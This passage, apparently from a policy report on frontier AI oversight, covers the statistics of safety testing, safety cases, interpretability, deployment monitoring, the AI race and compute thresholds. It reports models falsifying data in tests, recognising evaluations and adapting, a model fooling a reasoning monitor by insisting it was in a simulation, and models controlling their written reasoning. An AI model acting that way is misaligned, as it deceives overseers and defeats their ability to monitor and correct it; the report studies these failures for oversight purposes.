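(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show it.

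| Runs with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day still possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bound of one in a billion, like the airliner's, would take three billion clean runs.

The bound also holds only if the test runs resemble real use. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model had a reason to falsify data. In 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing, which gives a bound of 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified data 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than ten times that bound.

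Test runs are also often not independent, because testers repeat the same few scenarios many times. If each scenario either always or never causes a failure, 10,000 runs of 100 scenarios amount to only 100 observations. Even if every run passes, up to 3% of scenarios could still be dangerous.

### The safety case

Since no single test is enough, some developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case has a main claim, evidence such as test results and operating records, and an argument that connects the two. Engineers start it early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Critics can see what supports each step of the argument, which is harder with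 a list of scores.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, produced an early example for frontier models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with its decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The main claim is that this risk is "very low but not negligible". Four smaller claims support it:

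1. Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. People have used earlier models widely without warning signs, and researchers who tried to create such a model on purpose found it difficult.
2. Anthropic found no such goals in Opus 4.6. It looked in simulated scenarios, in the model's internal workings and in records of pilot use, and also drew on external testing.
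3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. The evidence includes tests of its skill at sabotage and at concealing its reasoning.
4. Opus 4.6 would find it very difficult to carry out an ambitious harmful plan under Anthropic's security and monitoring, because it has limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to complete long projects.

Anthropic considers none of the first three claims sufficient alone. The second depends heavily on the third, because an assessment that finds no problems means little if the model can recognise that it is being tested and adapt. METR (2026), which reviewed an unredacted version, disagreed most on this point. It thought test awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the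 public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer does not have that kind of evidence when first deciding whether to release a model.

The other claims will hold only for a limited time. Anthropic says that the first holds only because Opus 4.6 closely resembles its predecessor. A future developer may not be able to make the fourth claim. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks models can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

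One of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, before Anthropic published the safety case, but the company found it only in August. The incident does not refute the safety case's main claim, because a model can recklessly pursue its assigned task without having hidden goals. But the case relied partly on an absence of warning signs, and Anthropic had missed this one in its records.

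In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. By the release of Mythos 5.1, it had raised its rating for alignment risks to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Neither rating is tied to a number, so a regulator cannot compare them with the one-in-a-billion figure for airliners.

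### What interpretability and outside evaluators add

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to explain its behaviour, and can sometimes detect what it leaves out of its written reasoning. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings. The model clearly mentioned being tested in its writing mainly when the scenario was extreme or obviously a test.

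The method also helped investigate the PyPI attack, but only slightly. Anthropic found weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. Bengio and colleagues warn that interpretability methods require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. For now, these methods can give investigators a reason to suspect a model but can't show that it is trustworthy.

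Outside evaluators can check a company's reasoning as well as its model. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests.

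Evaluators can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. But evaluators often have little time, and companies decide how much access to give them. Apollo had three days with Astra. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that days later it committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company.

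### Can monitoring in use fill the gap?

Because tests are limited, a developer could release a model to a few users first and watch what happens. Actual use is the most realistic test, and a service with a million uses a day passes three million in three days. If something goes wrong, the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw access before more people depend on the model. METR's review of Opus 4.6 shows that experience in use can reasonably raise confidence in a model.

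A developer can count only the failures it detects. After n uses with no detected failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n if monitors catch every failure, but 3/(r × n) if they catch only a fraction r. If monitors catch 10% of failures, three million uses with no detected failure give a bound of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. Nobody knows r for subtle failures, such as a model quietly weakening a piece of safety research.

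Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

- New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.
- The filters against cyber misuse on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.
- The filters that block dangerous actions by its coding agents would have blocked two.
- New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too.

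These results are encouraging for live blocking, but Anthropic ran the check after it knew what to look for. The public safeguards against cyber misuse were all off during the incidents because the models were being tested. Monitoring can also lapse unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap had affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risk.

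Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its reasoning could more easily keep incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, but treats this as an extra layer and says there is no substitute for a well-aligned model.

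Monitoring gives more assurance against some harms than others. A developer can learn quickly from failures that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. But if a failure is rare and catastrophic, the first one the developer sees may be the one it was trying to prevent. Staged release also starts with trusted users, who are the least likely to attempt an attack, so a first month without attacks is little evidence of what criminals will do once they have access. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), anyone can run a copy without the monitors, and the developer cannot take it back.

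## How falling behind becomes a security risk

Longer tests and staged releases take time, during which rivals and criminals can keep improving their tools. A country that falls behind can lose security in three ways: a rival state gains a military or intelligence advantage, attackers have better tools than defenders, or a foreign supplier withdraws a model the country depends on. These harms affect different people and develop at different speeds.

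### A rival state gains an advantage

Even some people who want AI development to slow down, including Anthropic's chief executive, argue that democracies must stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls building AI too fast reckless, but warns that failing to build it either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In an earlier essay, reported on by Semafor, he warned that autocratic states could use AI for repression and called for controls on chip exports to China.

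A lead in AI would probably matter first in intelligence work, because a cyber operation needs little more than software and computers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a state that alone had such a model could attempt 10,000 break-ins for less than $2 million, although attempts would fail more often on networks with alert defenders than they did on the test network. A military advantage would take longer, because armed forces have to buy equipment and train people to use it.

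The whole population of the lagging country would be harmed, and its allies might be too. Even if the country caught up within months, a rival would still know any secrets it had already read.

Critics dispute how much a small lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter, and calls Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". This criticism is fair when applied to claims about a few months' lead in general ability, but it has less force for cyber operations, where tests show directly what a better model can do.

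### Attackers get the tools first

The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage over defenders in the short to medium term. By convention, a software company often has up to 90 days to fix a serious flaw before the finder makes it public. Attackers used to need weeks to build a working attack after a flaw became public, but frontier models can reportedly do it in less than a day. The fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw.

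Attackers don't need the best model to exploit security fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's research, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download and run the model. The researchers used it to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

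Organizations that are slow to update their systems suffer most of this harm. Banks must test changes before installing them, and many organizations rely on old systems built without security in mind. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Axios reported that in April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, not years (*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026).

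The ESRB thinks defenders will probably benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they have from earlier technologies. Until then, defenders have a head start only while the best cyber models remain under their developers' control. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. That time ends permanently when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

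### A supplier withdraws access

Anthropic's withdrawal of its latest models from European institutions in 2026 had an immediate effect. Losing access hurts businesses and public bodies that have built a model into their work. The supplier can restore access just as quickly, but a country that wants its own replacement needs chips, data centres and skilled people, which take years to assemble. The ESRB counts only one prominent developer based in the EU, the French company Mistral, and warns that foreign governments could use access to models as leverage.

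American politicians have a similar worry about China. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the US economy already use Chinese open-weight models, because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compare this to the earlier US experience with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee called their equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

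The comparison is imperfect because a Chinese developer cannot switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, which UK AISI counts as a benefit of open weights. China could stop publishing new models or start charging for them, and the committee thinks it has begun to charge. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Still, a downloaded model gives a European bank a fallback if it loses access to American models. Published weights can protect a country from being cut off by its suppliers, but they can also give criminals better tools.

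### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams will be if the first to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a random skill level c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

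A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e, called enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with haste.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when

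s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. It rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

When everyone's skill is public, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from doing so. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without being challenged.

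The table gives the risk of disaster that follows from their formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | All skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With µ at 1 instead of 2, the figures for two teams with an enmity of 1 rise to 50%, 67% and 67%.

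Information about skill can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. The race is always at least as safe when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

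In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to complete ignorance about how capable each team was. Today outside evaluators often rank a new model within weeks, so the race has moved towards public information. It also has many entrants. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China.

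The assumptions are too simple for the percentages to serve as forecasts. The imagined race has one finish line and one winner, every team is equally hostile to every other, and no regulator can step in. In reality, companies release models every few months, and the second-best model still sells. Precautions may also improve a product, since customers don't want an agent that cheats at its work. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a gradual race.

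Their assumption that each team's skill is independent of the others' now looks especially doubtful. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, so progress by the leader also helps its followers. In the essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through distillation, espionage and smuggled chips. The more Chinese companies derive from the United States, the less an American company extends its lead by hurrying.

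### How large the gap is

The gap between Chinese and American models is not quite the same as the gap between open and closed ones, though the leading open models are now Chinese. Recent estimates, in months, include:

- Chinese and US models, general ability: an average of seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, with a range of four to 14, on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- Open and closed models, general ability: four months on average between January and May 2026, on the same Epoch AI index.
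- DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from spring 2026, and leading US models: about eight months across five fields, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Open and closed models, cyber skill: four to seven months according to UK AISI in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025.
- Open and closed models, cyber skill: six to seven months according to Epoch AI in October 2026.

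Other observers thought the gap had almost vanished in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce) quotes an American researcher who said China had caught up.

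In security tests, however, Kimi K3 trailed the best US models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on The Last Ones on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

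Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. These results suggest a short gap if an attacker needs to succeed only once, but a longer one if the attacker needs to succeed reliably. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind in general, with a median guess of six.

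The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to the gap on unfamiliar work.

Percentages are harder still to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026 (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another 94, the gap is about 3%, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes.

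A gap of four to eight months is therefore a reasonable working range for late 2026, with six to seven for cyber skill. The gap may soon widen. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a possible gap of up to nine months.

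The difference in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage to shrink to 11 times in memory but grow to nine times in computing power per gigabyte, which would still leave its total output at about 100 times Huawei's.

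Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite this shortage, helped by efficient methods, distillation and computers rented abroad. The gap in months is therefore a poor measure of what it would take for them to lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. The American advantage in computing also depends on export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

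### What a delay of weeks costs

The voluntary US scheme gives the government 30 days of early access, about a sixth of a six-month gap. But the developer can keep training its next model during the review, so its technical lead need not shrink by 30 days. The delays also don't add up over successive models, because if every release waits 30 days, users are always 30 days behind where they could have been.

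Defenders lose more, because a software company can't use a model to find its own flaws until it has access. A 30-day wait takes up between a seventh and a quarter of a preparation time of four to seven months. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one could match the cyber skill of September's GPT-6 Astra around March or April 2027. Delaying a model's release may also slow its imitators, who can't train on its answers until they can use it, which would give defenders back some of that time.

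Slowing development shrinks a lead more than delaying a release does. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and starts to advance at half speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after 12 months. If the rival depends on American models and therefore slows to three-quarters speed, it needs 24 months. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that governments should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, rather than how large it is today.

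Each month of lead may also give a larger advantage than it used to. On AISI's first estimate of how fast cyber time horizons double, a model six months ahead could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long, compared with about 2.4 times as long on its revised estimate from February.

Losing all access to foreign models would harm a country that depends on them far more than a delay of weeks would. Faster releases by its supplier do not reduce the risk of losing access.

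### Is the race real, and is it worth winning?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees the race as mainly commercial, with companies competing for customers and investors. On this view, each company hurries partly because it expects the others to, and regulation could change that. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down, which suggests that the pace isn't inevitable. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning, so Amodei is hardly a neutral judge of how fast everyone should go.

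The usual objection to a slowdown is that American companies can agree among themselves but cannot bind China. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and even Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But American companies that are racing mainly against one another could slow down somewhat without stopping, and still keep their lead over China if it is large enough.

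A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal it. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Distillation gives a rival an imperfect copy, but stealing the weights would give it the whole model. In the race model, that theft would reduce the lead, Δ, to zero and leave the leader no room for caution. Skipping four weeks of security work to protect a 26-week lead therefore shrinks the expected lead if it raises the chance of theft by more than 4/26, or about 15 percentage points. The delay to Z.ai's model is early evidence that companies can at least reduce distillation.

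Faster development doesn't guarantee that defenders will use the results. A hospital with outdated systems gains little from a model that finds flaws the hospital cannot fix. Supporters of open models reply that defenders can use them immediately. Hugging Face, for example, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach. A software company with early access to a model can also repair a flaw for all its customers, but the Firefox experiment shows that attackers may act before customers receive the repair. Quicker updates might improve security more than getting a new model a few weeks sooner.

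Finally, a lead may be worthless if the leader cannot control its own model. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The race model allows a rough comparison between losing and winning unsafely. If enmity is 0.5 and the rival's safety level, meaning its probability of success, is 0.9, losing has an expected payoff of 0.45. Losing is then better than winning with a safety level below 0.45. If the rival's safety level is only 0.3, the expected payoff from losing falls to 0.15.

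The case for racing thus depends partly on how careful the rival is. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests, which is a reason not to rely on Chinese developers to be more cautious. But American developers have also had incidents, which weakens the assumption that their lead would be safe. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. If so, it is worth using part of a lead to work on safety, and a country that is six months ahead can devote more time to this than one that is six weeks ahead.

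## Which models the rules cover

Specialists need days or weeks to assess one frontier model thoroughly, and developers release far more models than any regulator could assess. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. The European Commission usually treats a model above that level as general-purpose if it generates text, speech, images or video. Regulators therefore need a quick way to pick out the models worth examining closely. They can look at how much computation went into training, let officials designate models on wider criteria, or test directly for a dangerous ability.

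### Counting training compute

For a standard language model, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

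6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Only the second model exceeds this threshold, but the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true total for either model could be on the other side of it.

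Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large difference between them may reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

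The EU total includes the computation a developer uses for initial training, fine-tuning and generating private training data, even data it throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The total excludes computation used only to test the model.

### Where the lines are and how many models cross them

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Both impose their fullest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature had first passed a version that used a threshold of $100 million in computing spending instead of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.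 South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, and the government's 2025 draft of that decree also used 10^26 FLOP.

The AI Act has no revenue test for systemic risk. Such a test can miss a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) point out in *Global AI Governance Overview* that the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk rules by publishing its model under an open licence.

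The table combines Epoch AI's counts from May and mid-2025.

| Training compute above | Where the line matters | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: usually a general-purpose model | At least 324 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumed high-impact capabilities | 33, and possibly 22 more |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York and South Korea's draft decree | 2 |

The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both higher counts must have grown since. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

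All these numbers are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores, and when it checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

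### What training compute misses

Distillation can transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one. A 2025 version of the Commission's guidelines does not count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. A developer could therefore train one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, distil it into another with 5 × 10^24, and keep the second below every threshold for systemic or catastrophic risk. This is a serious gap, given how much Chinese developers seem to have gained from distilling American models.

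Companies that fine-tune another developer's model rarely come under the rules either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that far smaller amounts of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The Commission's threshold spares thousands of businesses from duties meant for frontier developers, but it doesn't account for how a modification affects the model.

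A model can also perform better when it uses more compute while answering. Letting it write a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand takes roughly a thousand times as much compute, or more, but adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes any duty based on compute at the time of use. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list using more compute at this stage as one of four ways to reach frontier abilities below a training threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that is already trained.

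Adding the compute used to train a model to the compute used to run it would not easily fix this. A harmless chatbot may use an enormous amount because millions of people ask it questions, while a single hacker may need only a little for a dangerous task. Separate rules for training and use may not last, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two are becoming harder to tell apart, even for an inspector who monitors the chips.

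### The case for a cheap first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is still the best measure for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny. Compute correlates with ability and risk, outsiders can verify it, and it is known early. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run starts, when there is no model to test yet, a developer can usually tell that the model will cross the compute threshold.

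A compute threshold also exempts most small developers. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and comments from Anthropic suggest that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A company with that budget can afford to file a notification.

A compute threshold can work as a first filter even if it misses some models, provided the regulator has another way to cover them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 has no such provision, so the California law does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it is. The objections to compute thresholds are therefore stronger against California's law than against the EU's.

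It is less clear where the line should be. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise it to 10^26, because the current one also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The consolidated AI Act of July 2026 still sets the line at 10^25. Raising it wouldn't solve the problem for long, since the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 18 months. If Epoch AI's projection is right, a line at 10^26 would already cover more models than Erben and colleagues intended.

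They also suggest a moving threshold, for example a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025 the largest run was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the 25 models above 10^25 FLOP for which Epoch AI gave a numerical estimate would have exceeded it.

A compute threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it stops covering older models even if they are as dangerous as before. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a given ability would have to lower the threshold over time instead, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute. Erben and colleagues also see reasons to raise it, since society may learn to defend itself against older models and regulators have limited staff. They leave the choice of goal to policymakers.

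### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model that it considers equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. These criteria could cover a small distilled model that a test based on compute alone would miss.

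Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't base this argument on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

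A better argument is that the model is no longer close to the frontier, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. The developer of the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could point out that Grok-3 used 38 times as much compute, and submit benchmark scores to show the difference in ability.

Designation is slower than a compute threshold because officials have to build a case for each model. A developer's duties under a designation based on these criteria begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again, and it may have replaced the model twice by then.

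The criteria are also becoming outdated. Annex XIII dates from 2024, before any model could take over a company network on its own. The Commission can update it, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document listed work on the designation criteria among the tasks to postpone. The Commission can still use the existing criteria in the meantime.

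### A secret test of cyber skill

The US government uses cyber capabilities, not training compute, to decide which models are covered. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

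This test measures the dangerous ability itself, so it can catch a model that is small, distilled or heavily fine-tuned. Keeping the tasks secret also helps, because a developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to do badly on published tasks, and publishing them might show foreign attackers which weaknesses the agency worries about.

But outsiders cannot check whether the testers found everything a model can do, or whether they treat all companies alike. Developers can't plan around a secret threshold, whereas anyone can estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens before training starts. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts the classified process with the EU's public criteria. The order lets developers ask whether a model still under development would be covered, and allows the government to share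 its assessments with them. It doesn't require the agency to publish its designations, so a bank may not know whether a model it uses is covered.

The test has other limits that publication would not remove. It covers only cyber skill, so it would miss a model that excels at designing pathogens but not at hacking. Participation is voluntary, and if a company declines, the agency may have to wait until the model is public to test it. The tests also need constant renewal, since even AISI's Zero Energy range can no longer tell the best models apart.

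### Combining capability and safety tests

In another study for the JRC, Vanschoren recommends two triggers for the EU's systemic-risk label, combining tests of general ability with safety benchmarks, which measure how readily a model produces harmful output or behaves harmfully. Ability tests alone could flag very able models that aren't dangerous and miss less able ones that may still give effective help with a cyberattack. The proposal is Vanschoren's own, not an official position of the JRC or the Commission.

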